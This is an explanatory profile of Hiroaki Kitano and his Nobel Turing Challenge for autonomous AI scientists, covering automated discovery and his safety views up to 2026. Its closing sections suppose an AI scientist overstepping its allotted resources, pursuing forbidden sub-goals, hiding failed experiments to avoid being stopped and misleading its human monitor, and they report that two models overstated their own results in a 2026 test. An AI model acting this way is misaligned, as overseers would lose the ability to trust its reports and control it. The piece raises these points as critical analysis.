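# Hiroaki Kitano on AI for Science and AI Safety

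## Who is Hiroaki Kitano, and what did he challenge AI researchers to do?

Hiroaki Kitano is a Japanese computer scientist and biologist who runs Sony Computer Science Laboratories (Sony CSL), a research company within the Sony group. In the 1990s he founded RoboCup, the international football competition for robots. Since 2016 he has urged AI researchers to build a machine that makes scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, a proposal now called the Nobel Turing Challenge. He also advises governments on AI. According to the World Economic Forum's *Hiroaki Kitano*, a short biography, he sits on the expert panel for the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review of the capabilities and risks of advanced AI chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Sony CSL's *Hiroaki Kitano* also lists roles with Japan's AI Strategy Council and its AI Safety Institute.

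Kitano was Chief Technology Officer of Sony Group from April 2022 to March 2025. Sony (2025) appointed him Chief Technology Fellow from 1 April 2025, and he remains president and chief executive of Sony CSL. Some official lists, including the OECD's *Hiroaki Kitano*, still list him as Chief Technology Officer.

### From parallel computers to biology

Kitano earned a degree in physics in 1984, joined the electronics firm NEC, and went to Carnegie Mellon University in the United States as a visiting researcher in 1988. There he built AI systems that used large amounts of data and ran on massively parallel computers, which have many processors working at once. This work won him the Computers and Thought Award, a leading prize for young AI researchers, in 1993. He joined Sony CSL the same year and has led it since 2011.

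He then spent about twenty years on biology. He helped pioneer systems biology, which studies how the behaviour of a cell or body arises from the interactions of its molecules. The field relies heavily on computer models and large-scale measurement. In 2001 he founded the Systems Biology Institute, a private non-profit laboratory in Tokyo, and he later became a professor at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, where he now holds an adjunct post.

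One early hope of systems biology was a "virtual human", a model detailed enough to stand in for a patient. Kitano (2021), in *Nobel Turing Challenge*, conceded that the attempts had fallen short. Biologists could make precise models of small systems or rough models of large ones, but not precise models of large ones. He attributed this partly to the limits of the human mind and partly to the way scientists work. A large, precise model requires investigating almost every interaction in it, but most of those interactions lead to no discovery of their own, and no research group will keep at such a task for years. In a magazine column, *グランドチャレンジの追求* ("The pursuit of grand challenges"), Kitano (2017) traced his new proposal directly to his time in biology, which had left him with a strong sense of how little people can do when they have to think in language.

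### RoboCup and the grand challenge

He made the proposal in two articles in the spring of 2016. He wrote *Artificial Intelligence to Win the Nobel Prize and Beyond* (Kitano, 2016) in English for AI researchers. The other, *The Day AI Wins the Nobel Prize and the Future of Humanity*, appeared in the journal of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence. An English translation of it later went to the Japanese government with the *Proposals from Visionary Council* by Kitano, Kobayashi and colleagues.

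In both he argued from the history of grand challenges, which are public, long-range technical goals that researchers pursue chiefly for their by-products. Few people needed a machine that played chess, but building one produced search algorithms and parallel computing techniques that engineers used elsewhere. Kitano drew a second lesson from chess. In 1963 a well-known AI anthology dismissed brute-force computing for all but trivial problems, and the common view was that programs would have to imitate human players' rules of thumb. The machines that eventually won relied on computing power, a vast memory of past games and the ability to learn. Kitano had predicted something like this in 1993 and 1994, and by 2016 he considered himself vindicated, because a large enough difference in quantity had become a difference in quality.

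Kitano helped create RoboCup, which aims to build a team of fully autonomous humanoid robots that can beat the reigning FIFA World Cup champions by 2050. In an interview published by RoboCup (2017), he explained that he chose football by asking what society would need from robots and AI in twenty or thirty years, then looking for one task that would require all the necessary technologies and that the public could immediately understand. At the first tournament, in Nagoya in 1997, the robots moved so little that five minutes into the match, television crews asked him when it would start.

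RoboCup produced useful by-products long before reaching its goal. Raffaello D'Andrea, whose Cornell University team had played in the league for small robots, helped to found Kiva Systems, which made robots that carry goods around warehouses. Amazon bought it in 2012 for $775 million and renamed it Amazon Robotics. A member of a French team co-founded Aldebaran Robotics, which built the humanoid robot Nao. RoboCup also added a league for rescue robots, and search teams used technology from it for three weeks at the World Trade Center after the September 2001 attacks. Engineers later hardened a robot from the Chiba Institute of Technology, a champion of that league, against radiation and sent it to the Fukushima nuclear disaster site.

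These stories come from Kitano himself, and it is hard to know whether something like Kiva would have come about without a football tournament. He did acknowledge that rescue robots needed a good deal of adaptation at each disaster site and that humanoid robots had progressed more slowly than he expected. In 2017 they could walk but could not yet run freely or jump. He also saw an advantage in his new challenge: every partial success in biomedical research helps with a problem that is already useful, while engineers have to apply the results of a football contest to a useful problem afterward.

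### What he thinks is wrong with human science

In 2016, Kitano complained that scientific discovery is still a cottage industry. Instruments and data analysis have advanced enormously, but discovery itself depends on one person's intuition and luck, as it did before the industrial revolution. He blamed several limits of human thought, using biomedicine as his example.

The most obvious is the volume of papers. Biomedical researchers published over a million a year when he wrote, and Kitano later put the figure above two million in *AI as a Scientist*, the companion page to a TED talk. No one can read all the literature in even a single speciality. Kitano called this the "information horizon", after the cosmic horizon beyond which light never reaches an observer. His group had met the problem while drawing maps of how molecules interact inside cells. To map even one modest signalling system,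 people had to go through hundreds of papers by hand, sometimes more than a thousand. Finished maps generally went out of date because nobody had time to add new findings.

Reading more papers would not be enough, because the papers are ambiguous. Kitano picked an ordinary sentence from a yeast study, which reported that a protein called Msn5 exports a complex of two other proteins from the cell nucleus. The sentence leaves unclear where the complex goes, whether Msn5 itself is inside the nucleus, and whether the statement holds for every chemical form of these proteins. A biologist fills some of these gaps from general knowledge and has to search other papers for the rest, and two biologists may fill them differently. Images of experiments have the same problem.

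Categories are another source of error. Doctors and biologists sort what they see into a few conveniently named groups, but many diseases are collections of subtypes with different causes. Kitano's Japanese article gave the example of Marfan syndrome, a rare genetic disease. A quarter of patients waited between five and thirty years for a diagnosis, and 40 per cent of those were first given a wrong one. Coarse categories can also make a good drug look useless. If a company designs a drug for one subtype but tests it on patients with a mix of subtypes, most of them will not respond. A finer classification might solve this, but Kitano admitted that people might then be unable to understand what each category meant.

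He attributed these difficulties to a cognitive bias inherent in language. People describe the same phenomenon in different words and can use the same words for different phenomena. He liked to quote the semanticist Alfred Korzybski's remark that the map is not the territory.

His last example was what he called the "minority report" problem. If 997 out of 1,000 papers agree and three do not, the three may be wrong. They may also correctly describe what happens under unusual conditions, which could be the start of a major discovery. Few researchers would find them, and anyone who did would have to judge them against a literature that contains errors, irreproducible results and some fraud.

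The numbers here are a thought experiment, and Kitano did not estimate how many discoveries scientists have missed in this way. His list also supports some kinds of machine help better than others. A computer can read more papers than a person, but if it learns from those papers, it also picks up their gaps and biases, and it cannot work out which of the three dissenters to believe through speed alone. Kitano recognised this and called the skill an AI would need "twilight-zone reasoning", meaning inference from material that may be ambiguous, mistaken or fabricated. He considered it one of the unsolved parts of the challenge.

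### How the proposal got its name

Press accounts differ on when the Nobel Turing Challenge began. The Manila Times (2024) dated both the proposal and the name to 2021, while Scientific American's *Will AI Ever Win Its Own Nobel?*, a reprint of a *Nature* article from October 2025, dated both to 2016. The proposal does date to 2016, but the Manila Times is right about the name, which appears in neither of the two 2016 articles.

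The earliest securely dated text to use the name appears to be Kitano's submission to the Japanese government's Moonshot research programme for a meeting on 23 May 2019, which Japan's Cabinet Office documented in *Visionary Council on the Moonshot Research and Development Program (Third Meeting)* (2019). He also gave a talk in Luxembourg under the same title, possibly earlier; Chronicle.lu announced it for 11 May, but the year is uncertain. Others were using the name by 2020, when a first "Nobel-Turing" workshop took place in London. WASP (2024), a Swedish AI research programme, modelled its own workshop on that one. The 2021 paper then set out the challenge in full, and Sony CSL counts 2021 as the year he established it.

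"Turing" in the name refers to the test that the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1950, which a machine passes if people who converse with it in writing cannot tell it from a human. The name was an odd choice for Kitano, because in 2016 he had contrasted his proposal with Turing's test. He wanted superhuman ability in one field and saw little reason to invest in a machine that only matched existing researchers. In the 2021 paper, he left open whether an AI would be indistinguishable from the best human scientists or would make discoveries in a pattern of its own.

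### The goals of 2021 and the test of success

The paper appeared in *npj Systems Biology and Applications*, where Kitano was editor-in-chief. He declared this as a competing interest and said he took no part in reviewing the paper or deciding whether to publish it.

Kitano challenged AI researchers to develop "AI Scientists" that carry out research autonomously, make major discoveries and win a Nobel Prize by 2050. He defined an AI Scientist as a shifting collection of software and laboratory hardware, possibly including human experts, that generates hypotheses, tests them, learns from the results and decides what to do next. He divided the mission into two goals. The first is to build an AI Scientist that is highly autonomous and makes discoveries at scale. The second is to build one that chooses its research topics strategically and can explain, in publications and by other means, why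 a discovery matters, how it was made and how it might affect society.

Kitano drew a strict distinction between automation and autonomy. An automated system carries out steps that people have specified, while an autonomous one chooses its own steps and eventually its own questions. The British computer scientist Ross King and his colleagues built two "robot scientists", Adam and Eve, for yeast genetics and drug screening. Both could run experiments with little help, but Kitano considered them only automated because people had designed both the problem and the procedure in detail. He expected the move from automation to autonomy to be among the hardest parts of the challenge.

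In 2019 Kitano's test for whether the challenge had been met was an AI winning a Nobel Prize without anyone finding out what it was. He used the same test in *Creating the Engine of Scientific Discovery*, a set of lecture slides. In the 2021 paper he set a slightly lower bar, and would regard the challenge as practically achieved once the Nobel committee had reason to worry about whether a possible laureate was a person or a machine. He thought such confusion quite possible, and cited Satoshi Nakamoto, the inventor of Bitcoin, whose work people took seriously although nobody had met him or knew who he was. A developer could give an AI Scientist a name, a researcher's identification number and a stream of well-written papers.

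As a measure of scientific ability, this test is weak because it rewards laboratories for hiding the machine's role. Scientific American noted that only people and organisations can currently receive a Nobel Prize, so a laboratory that openly credited its machine with a great discovery would not confuse the committee and would, strictly speaking, fail the test. Kitano's other remarks suggest that this weakness would not have troubled him. He described the prize as a symbol that shows the level of discovery he has in mind and provokes argument, and he thought the project's value lay in machines that keep making discoveries, whether or not they win awards. He did not expect AI to make every major discovery, but he wanted a continuous flow of discoveries at the level of a Nobel Prize, which he hoped to get by having machines test as many hypotheses as they could.

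## How would an AI Scientist make discoveries, and how far have machines come?

Kitano's AI Scientist would test hypotheses without first selecting those that look important. Human researchers have limited time and money, so they choose questions that seem likely to lead to something significant. Kitano calls this the value-driven approach. His alternative, exploration-driven search, tries to maximise the chance of a discovery of any size. He expects some small results to prove important or to lead to something that is.

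### The 2021 design

The process starts with software that reads papers and databases and converts their statements into a knowledge graph, a network whose points might be proteins or diseases and whose links record how one affects another. The system then uses the graph to generate many hypotheses, for example by proposing links that nobody has reported. Kitano cited a program that predicted relationships between molecules and diseases using only articles published at least a year before researchers discovered those relationships. Such results suggest that the literature contains usable clues, though a program's value also depends on how many of its other predictions were wrong.

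The system then breaks each hypothesis into smaller ones. Suppose that either hypothesis B, or C and D together, would explain a biological process. Each hypothesis depends on interactions between molecules, and if B and C depend on the same interaction, an experiment on it would provide evidence about both explanations. In a mass search, each letter stands for a whole set of related hypotheses, and the system works out which sets it has to settle first and what data it needs. Some processes, such as a cell's sudden switch from one state to another, depend on the behaviour of an entire network, so the machine would also have to rebuild that network and analyse how it behaves over time.

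Where databases lack the data, robots run the experiments. Kitano cited an analysis of more than 1,600 papers, which found that robots already on sale could carry out 86 to 89 per cent of the experimental protocols in them. He expected the harder work to lie in connecting the separate machines and automating what remained. Reading a paper well enough to repeat its experiment is also becoming possible. Omron Sinic X, a Japanese company with a separate project but a similar ambition for 2050, has an AI that reads organic chemistry papers and carries out the syntheses they describe, according to Technology Networks' *Could an AI Win the Nobel Prize?*

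The results go back into the knowledge graph, and the cycle starts again. Engineers call this a closed loop.

### What happens when papers disagree

The scientific literature is full of contradictions, and a single graph cannot hold two contradictory statements and remain consistent. Kitano's solution is to split the graph. If one paper reports that protein A activates protein B and another reports that it does not, the system makes two versions of the graph, each consistent in itself, and estimates how probable each one is. If a later experiment shows that A activates B only at high temperatures, both papers were right under their own conditions, and the system merges the versions. If it shows that the first laboratory used a contaminated sample, the system discards the version that relied on that sample and rechecks every hypothesis that depended on the discarded claim.

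This would preserve the rare dissenting papers that worried Kitano in 2016, because the system keeps a minority view until evidence rules it out. It could also become unmanageable, since twenty independent disagreements with two sides each produce 2<sup>20</sup>, or just over a million, consistent versions of the same field. Software can store the common parts once, and Kitano pointed to established methods for tracking which conclusions depend on which assumptions. The system would still have to decide which disagreements were worth testing experimentally.

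### The horizon problem

Kitano's main argument for testing unpromising hypotheses is what he calls the horizon problem. A search that always pursues the most promising result works well if each step towards a great discovery looks more valuable than the last. If the path runs through several dull findings, the search stops before reaching the discovery, and nobody can tell in advance which dull findings lead to one. Kitano acknowledged that nobody can rigorously measure the expected significance of a discovery, so his diagrams of the problem are only conceptual.

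One of Kitano's examples is the work of the Kyoto biologist Shinya Yamanaka, who shared the 2012 Nobel Prize in medicine for turning ordinary mouse cells into stem cells that can develop into almost any tissue. Kitano described this work as a search followed by optimisation, and thought the method was well suited to a future AI Scientist.

Takahashi and Yamanaka (2006), in *Induction of Pluripotent Stem Cells from Mouse Embryonic and Adult Fibroblast Cultures*, started with 24 candidate genes. Any combination might have been the answer, so there were 2<sup>24</sup>, or 16,777,216, possible subsets, including the empty one. Even if they had known they needed exactly four genes, they would have had 10,626 sets to choose from.

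They first added each gene individually to fibroblasts, a common type of connective-tissue cell, and none worked. Then they added all 24 together and got 22 colonies of apparently reprogrammed cells. Next they made 24 mixtures, each with one gene missing. Ten genes seemed to matter, because leaving out any one of them delayed the colonies and reduced their number. Repeating the procedure with those ten left four: Oct3/4, Sox2, Klf4 and c-Myc. These 34 removal tests replaced a search through all 10,626 possible sets of four. Including the single genes and the final checks on sets of three and two, they tested about seventy combinations.

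The shortcut can fail when two genes can do the same job, because removing either one changes nothing and the researcher may wrongly drop both. It also finds only one answer when there may be several. In his Nobel lecture, *The Winding Road to Pluripotency*, Yamanaka (2012) reported that his group later replaced c-Myc, which can cause cancer, with other genes.

Choosing the 24 genes saved far more work than the removal tests did. A mouse has roughly 20,000 genes, which make about 6.7 quadrillion sets of four. Narrowing the list to 24 cut the number of sets by a factor of more than 600 billion, while removing genes one at a time cut the remaining work by a factor of about 300. Yamanaka had guessed that the genes that keep embryonic stem cells in their flexible state could also restore that state in other cells. That guess determined what he looked for when he used a computer program to compare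 catalogues of active genes in different tissues. His students then spent years studying the genes the program picked out. An earlier list had 100 genes, according to The Scientist's *More reprogramming clues (maybe)*.

Other parts of the story support Kitano. Yamanaka did not expect to find the answer among the 24 genes and was already preparing to screen many more. His student Kazutoshi Takahashi suggested adding all 24 at once as practice for that larger screen. Their test for reprogrammed cells also relied on mice that might have been discarded in a search that abandoned every uninteresting result. The group had disabled a gene called Fbx15 in these mice, expecting the embryos to die, but the mice were normal. In disabling it, however, the researchers had inserted a drug-resistance gene that switches on only in cells resembling those of an early embryo. If a fibroblast from one of these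 mice survived the drug, it was probably on its way to becoming a stem cell.

### Can a machine ask every question?

In his TED talk, Kitano said that a human scientist has perhaps thirty productive years and must bet on a specific question, whereas an AI "can ask every question". He had argued in 2021 that this approach includes the traditional one, because the machine will generate every question a person might choose.

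Systematic search has a good precedent in biology, where researchers used to measure the activity of a few genes they thought important. When they became able to measure every gene, they found things they had not been looking for, including large amounts of RNA that does not code for proteins. Kitano also pointed to the many proteins about which little is known. Each has only a small chance of being a useful drug target, but testing them all might produce many useful targets. A systematic search makes sense in both cases because the list is finite and the same test works for every item on it.

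Most of science has no such list. The summary of Kitano's talk gives the intended scale as billions of hypotheses and millions of experiments, or about a thousand hypotheses for every experiment. One experiment can sometimes settle many hypotheses, and computers can easily reject others, but the machine will still have to choose which hypotheses to test. Kitano acknowledged in 2021 that an AI Scientist would have limited resources, and he called the problem of how to sample the possible hypotheses one of the most important areas for research.

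An experiment also detects only what someone designed it to detect. Yamanaka's mice could reveal reprogramming because he had already decided it was worth looking for. Even a lucky accident leads to a discovery only if someone recognises it. Kitano's other example was the discovery of conductive plastics, which began when an intern in Hideki Shirakawa's laboratory used far too much of a chemical and produced a thin film. Kitano wants robots to make such "mistakes" deliberately, for instance by trying concentrations a thousand times higher or lower than usual. That would produce more unusual films but also many failed reactions, and the machine would have to tell which results deserved another look.

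Large-scale exploration can therefore make up for poor guesses about where an answer lies. It helps much less with deciding what to measure or which results matter, so the claim that it replaces asking the right question is too strong.

### The lesson of chess and Go

When people call his approach hopelessly inefficient, Kitano replies that AI researchers once said the same about chess. He also cites Go, which has about 10<sup>170</sup> possible positions. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo learned from human games and then explored similar ways of playing. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with random moves, used no human games and became stronger than both AlphaGo and the best human players. Kitano takes this as evidence for the power of unbiased exploration.

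AlphaGo Zero did not rely on human habits, but neither it nor any other computer could try all 10<sup>170</sup> positions in Go. These programs learn to estimate which moves are promising and who is winning, and they use those estimates to decide which positions to examine. This is closer to the value-driven approach that Kitano wants to leave behind. It works because every game of Go ends with a clear result, so the program can play itself a huge number of times and correct its estimates.

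Kitano conceded that science differs from games in three ways. The number of possible hypotheses is open-ended and perhaps infinite; scientific knowledge is often vague or wrong, while a Go position is exact; and testing a hypothesis may require a slow and expensive experiment. He thought all three problems were manageable. To limit the number of hypotheses, he would start with those about the molecular mechanisms behind biological processes, and with ideas close to existing knowledge. His splitting graphs would deal with unreliable papers. Robots, miniature laboratory equipment and software that picks informative experiments would reduce the cost of testing.

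The first reply is sensible, but it relies on people to narrow the question. The second lets the machine keep track of disagreements, but it can often resolve them only through new experiments. The third reply therefore matters most. Automation can make each experiment cheaper and run many side by side, but each one still takes as long as the living cells need to respond. Takahashi and Yamanaka waited sixteen days to count their colonies. The chess analogy shows that experts can be wrong to dismiss large-scale computation, but it gives little reason to expect equally fast progress where every test takes days or weeks.

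### Robots in the laboratory

Ross King's Adam was the first machine to automate the cycle of proposing hypotheses and testing them by experiment. It looked for the genes responsible for "orphan" enzymes in yeast, which are enzymes whose genes nobody had identified. In 2016 Kitano called the result only "a moderate level of discovery". Another machine, Eve, looked for new uses for existing drugs and found that TP-470, originally a cancer drug, might work against malaria by blocking the enzyme DHFR. Both were early steps towards Kitano's first goal, autonomous discovery at scale.

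In another project that Kitano cited, a robot looked for the best way to grow retinal cells from human stem cells for medical use, among 200 million possible combinations of conditions. It used Bayesian optimisation, a method that builds a statistical model from the results so far and uses it to choose the next experiments. The search succeeded, which is good evidence that machines can optimise a procedure. But it is poor evidence for asking every question, since people had specified the goal and the method saved effort by skipping nearly all the possibilities.

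In an abstract for the *4th Nobel Turing Challenge Initiative Workshop* (2024), hosted in Tokyo by the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, King counted about a hundred robot scientists worldwide. He wrote that most were meant to improve a product rather than a scientific theory, and that there was no conclusive evidence that they saved time or money compared with people. His next machine, Genesis, is meant to run 1,000 cycles of hypothesis and experiment a day and build a model of yeast with thousands of parts. At that rate, a laboratory could begin tests of all 10,626 sets of four genes from Yamanaka's list within eleven days, but testing every set of four mouse genes would take about 18 billion years.

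Kitano's group has its own laboratory project, MANTA, short for "Multi-omics Analysis Platform for Nobel Turing challenge to develop AI scientists". OIST (2022) announced it with the company Corundum Systems Biology and a budget of 301 million yen over three years. MANTA was to automate the analysis of people's genomes, gut bacteria and the chemicals their bodies produce, so that laboratories in different countries could collect comparable data. In an article for 360info, Kitano gave March 2025 as the target for full automation. Both sources describe plans and don't report what MANTA achieved. The plan is also mainly about supplying data, and a laboratory could carry it out in full without a machine that chooses its own hypotheses.

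The Institute of Science Tokyo has opened a laboratory where ten robots conduct medical experiments without human operators on site, according to Tech Briefs' *Tokyo Lab Deploys AI-Powered Robots to Automate Scientific Discovery*. The institute aims to automate nearly the whole research process.

### Discoveries and failures in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025, AI agents were still much better at individual research tasks than at whole projects. Scientific American reported that Doug Downey of the Allen Institute for AI and his colleagues had tested 57 agents. The agents completed about 70 per cent of individual scientific tasks but only 1 per cent of projects that ran from an idea through an experiment to a full report. Progress since then has been fast, especially in mathematics.

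On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a statement about the limits of efficient computation that had been open since the late 1970s. Both came with versions that a computer can check, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson noted that month in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, was also proved using AI that month. These are major discoveries, and they count towards Kitano's first goal. However, two of his three difficulties almost disappear in mathematics, because a proof needs no laboratory and a program can check whether each step follows.

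They are weaker evidence of progress toward his second goal, which requires a machine to choose important topics and explain its discoveries, because mathematicians had posed these problems long ago. Another proof shows why explanation matters. In October 2026 OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and the other members of an outside committee accepted the proof that November but said that it did not properly credit the earlier human work it relied on.

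In a more contested case from biology, Anthropic announced in September 2026 that about 950 of its Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial system that biologists use to edit genes. This looks much like the exploration Kitano has in mind. CNN reported in October (*Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*) that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, considered the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic has said that it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot see them.

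If Mestre is right about the guidance, the find is weaker evidence of autonomy, which is central to the first goal. Either way, it falls short of the second goal, because in early October nobody yet knew what the enzymes do.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried to remove the problem of prior knowledge in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October 2026. It asked two models to invent an AI training method that would match a recent human one they had not seen. The models had thousands of dollars to spend on experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's improvement and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both also overstated their results when they wrote them up, which bears directly on the second goal. The test covered only one invention, but it is informative because the models worked in software, where they needed no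 robots and could run experiments quickly.

### Could an AI earn a Nobel Prize?

King told Scientific American that AI would "almost certain[ly]" become good enough to win Nobel Prizes, and that the question was whether this would take ten years or fifty. Sam Rodriques, who runs the research laboratory FutureHouse, expected a Nobel-worthy discovery by 2030 at the latest. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, accepted that AI could speed up science but considered talk of doing without human scientists hype. He argued that machines learn about the world only through their data and would struggle to generate new questions about it. That objection is weaker for a machine that runs its own experiments, as Kitano's would. The autumn's proofs also make it hard to argue that AI only rearranges what people already know.

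Grove (2026), in *Could an AI ever win a Nobel prize?*, interviewed several Nobel laureates for Times Higher Education and found that they disagree about AI's future in science. The biologist Michael Levitt compared Anthropic's coding tool to a colleague and predicted that robots would do all experiments in less than ten years. Craig Mello, who won the medicine prize in 2006, thought AI might eventually run whole research programmes without people. Walter Gilbert, a pioneer of molecular biology, feared that researchers who take their ideas from similar models may all end up asking the same questions, which would be the opposite of Kitano's wide exploration.

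The chemist Omar Yaghi's team gave ChatGPT a page and a half about their crystals and the checks they needed. Most of its suggestions were obvious, but the team would never have thought of a few of them, and after three rounds of experiments they had a more crystalline material than anyone had reported before. This took two weeks, while such work used to take years. Yet Yaghi drew almost the opposite conclusion from Kitano's. He said that when answers become plentiful, asking the right questions will be harder than finding the answers, and he did not expect AI to matter more than people to Nobel-winning research in his lifetime. Stefan Hell, another chemistry laureate, made a similar point about recognizing discoveries, saying that the Vikings reached America centuries before Columbus but their voyage changed little because nobody grasped what it meant.

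Two of the 2026 medicine laureates also see AI as a tool, according to Geo News' *AI can be new beginning for science, say Nobel medicine laureates* (2026). Georg Nagel said people still have to interpret its answers and check that they are true. Karl Deisseroth thought a machine could show that something is possible to understand, and people could then take the time to understand it themselves.

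## How much autonomy would he give AI in science, and what dangers does he see?

Kitano wants AI to become more than a tool, but he expects this to happen gradually. In 2021 he described laboratories first automating more of their work and then handing more of the decisions to AI. He thought working scientists would set the pace, because governments and companies would pay for these systems only if researchers found them useful. The systems that survived would therefore be those that worked well with people.

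### From tool to free run

At first, AI does isolated jobs, such as sorting images or searching papers, and a scientist tells it exactly what to do. The next systems combine software that forms hypotheses with robots that test them, but people still design the task in advance. Kitano put Adam and Eve at this stage.

In a semi-autonomous system, people choose the question and leave the machine to work out how to investigate it. As an example of a workable instruction, Kitano suggested finding a way to turn one type of body cell, X, into another, Y. The machine would choose which cells to start with, which proteins or chemicals to try and how to analyse the results. The task is a general version of the problem Yamanaka solved, and it has a clear test of success because a biologist can check whether the new cells are of type Y.

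Kitano thought the goals of curing cancer, extending human life to 150 years and minimising climate change were too abstract to give an AI. An order to cure cancer doesn't specify which cancer to start with, what counts as a cure or which side effects are acceptable. He thought later systems might achieve some of these goals, provided their users understood what the systems could do.

Some laboratories had reached roughly the semi-autonomous stage by 2025. That October, *Nature* described Coscientist, a system that uses language models to plan complex chemical reactions and robotic equipment to run them. The chemist Gabe Gomes and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University built it. Most scientists who used AI still treated it as an assistant for specific tasks.

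After that, the machine chooses its own questions. Kitano admitted that nobody yet knew how to build such a machine, but suggested two approaches. People could set a very broad goal and let the machine look for several ways to reach it, or the machine could explore outwards from its earlier discoveries. He had also discussed giving AI a form of curiosity in his Moonshot proposal. If people's interests come from their experience, machines with different research histories might develop different interests. He did not expect a single system with access to all information to make a major discovery.

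With the fewest restrictions, an institution might let its AI Scientist run freely and explore ideas that people would never think of. Kitano doubted that even this would be complete autonomy, because the owner's intentions would still influence the machine. He also thought the people running it should keep the intellectual property, since they decide to start it, monitor its progress and are responsible for the outcome.

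### Problem solver and explorer

Kitano expected money to limit this freedom. Large-scale experiments are expensive, so most institutions will watch what their machines do, and investors will favour topics that promise a good return. The machine will then judge problems and discoveries by its funders' values, a role Kitano called "AI Scientist as a Problem Solver".

He thought a problem solver was less likely to discover anything unexpected because its owners have already defined the problem. Researchers who expect a certain result may overlook evidence that points elsewhere, and they also run into the horizon problem. He therefore wanted a second role, "AI Scientist as an Explorer", for areas that look unpromising. He imagined many copies of the system, each specialising in a different field, that would exchange findings or merge. He cited CRISPR-Cas9 as a discovery that came from combining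 basic research in seemingly distant fields.

His argument explains why companies will prefer problem solvers, but not who would pay for explorers. Public funders are the obvious candidates, though they also like to know in advance what their money will produce.

In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) proposes a more cautious division of work. The AI continuously reviews hypotheses against new results and records which hypothesis led to each result, while scientists choose which experiments to pursue. By Kitano's reasoning, this would preserve the scientists' blind spots. But a person would have considered each experiment before it began, which cannot be guaranteed when an AI explores freely.

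### His warnings, from 2016 to 2026

Kitano gave his first warning at the end of his 2016 article for Japanese AI researchers. He wrote that this challenge differed from chess or football because it would lead to a machine that kept acquiring knowledge on its own. In the English translation, he described "a possibility that such system will evolve by itself beyond our control".

The Japanese original is less definite. Kitano wrote that the system might go on evolving after leaving our hands, which could mean a loss of control or simply a machine that no longer needs its makers' help. He also expected the system to accumulate knowledge faster than humanity could understand it. He proposed no safeguard against either possibility. He compared the machine to stone tools, the steam engine and the computer, and called the challenge the most important scientific project imaginable.

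By the time of the 2019 Moonshot proposal, his main worry was that Japan would fall behind. "He who rules scientific discovery rules the world", Kitano wrote. He thought a machine that worked day and night could give its developer exclusive knowledge in almost every field, with a far greater effect than a data monopoly. The first country or company to build one would gain an overwhelming advantage, and other companies would come to depend on whoever owned the new knowledge. He treated this concentration of power as a reason for Japan to make an all-out effort to take the lead, and proposed no limit on it.

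In January 2020 the Japanese government adopted something close to his idea, but without the Nobel Prize. Its Moonshot goal is to develop, by 2050, AI robots that learn by themselves and act alongside people. One target is a robot system that thinks and acts for itself in the natural sciences and looks for important principles and solutions. Kitano was one of several advisers, so it is hard to tell how much of this came from him.

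Kitano wrote more about danger in 2021, warning that an AI Scientist could make discoveries that harm people and the planet, and that the technology would eventually affect national security at the highest level. He wanted people to command and monitor these systems to prevent misuse. He thought strict ethical guidelines and some means of enforcing them might become necessary as the machines became more autonomous.

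That August he was more reassuring on a podcast from his Okinawa institute. "The robots aren't going to take over," he said, according to OIST's *When robots become researchers*. He expected AI Scientists to be fairly expensive, and thought that once people understood what these systems could do, international rules would stop anyone from using them to discover something extremely harmful.

His more recent public statements mostly discuss the benefits. He gave his TED talk, "Let AI Be a Scientist", in Vienna in 2025, and Sony CSL announced its online release in January 2026. The talk's companion page presents the AI Scientist as a powerful collaborator for human researchers and mentions no dangers. Sony CSL's *Interview with Hiroaki Kitano Featured in The Observer*, a short notice about an interview from October 2025, also mentions none. The 2021 paper appears to be his fullest public statement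 on control, which he published more than a year before ChatGPT came out.

### Does the danger lie with the owner?

In that paper Kitano wrote that what an AI Scientist discovers depends fully on how its owner uses it. This is reasonable when a government uses one to look for a new weapon, but less convincing for the later stages of his own plan, in which the machine chooses the questions.

Kitano objected to the goal "cure cancer" because he worried that a machine would be unable to turn such a vague order into experiments. His objection doesn't address many safety researchers' worry about a machine that could. It would have to set itself smaller goals, and its owner might have forbidden some of them. It might take more laboratory time than people had allowed, or hide a failed experiment that would lead them to end the project. An order to make as many discoveries as possible has the same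 problem, because almost any extra equipment or computing power would help.

This concern now appears in official Japanese research planning. In a February 2026 survey, the Japan Science and Technology Agency listed unsuitable sub-goals and superintelligence as risks under the heading of unexpected behaviour and loss of control. On Radio Davos, the World Economic Forum's podcast, Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, compared training an AI to raising a playful tiger cub without knowing whether it will become a dangerous adult.

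Kitano proposed an AI specialized in scientific discovery that would depend on people for money, samples and laboratory access. He wanted a human commander to guard against misuse, and the commander could also stop a machine that had started to pursue its own aims. This works only if the machine does not mislead the commander, and Kitano did not discuss the possibility that it might.

Even a well-meaning owner whose AI system follows instructions could cause harm. A system built to explore is supposed to test hypotheses without first filtering them by importance, and some of them will be dangerous. In 2016 Kitano wanted the system to generate even preposterous hypotheses. The limit he discussed was to exclude things that cannot happen in this world, which would not rule out a deadlier virus. Holding the people who run the system responsible gives them a reason to be careful and prevents a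 company from blaming its software, but it cannot undo a discovery once others know about it.

### Can people monitor what they do not understand?

Kitano told the government in 2019 that people might be unable to understand an AI's discoveries directly. He saw no guarantee that every law of nature takes a form we can grasp, so someone or something would have to approximate and simplify the findings for us. In 2021 he gave people the role of monitoring such AI systems.

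The two ideas are compatible only if the monitors can trust the simplified version. If the AI Scientist writes that version, the monitors depend on the system they are supposed to check. The two models that Epoch AI tested in 2026 overstated their own results.

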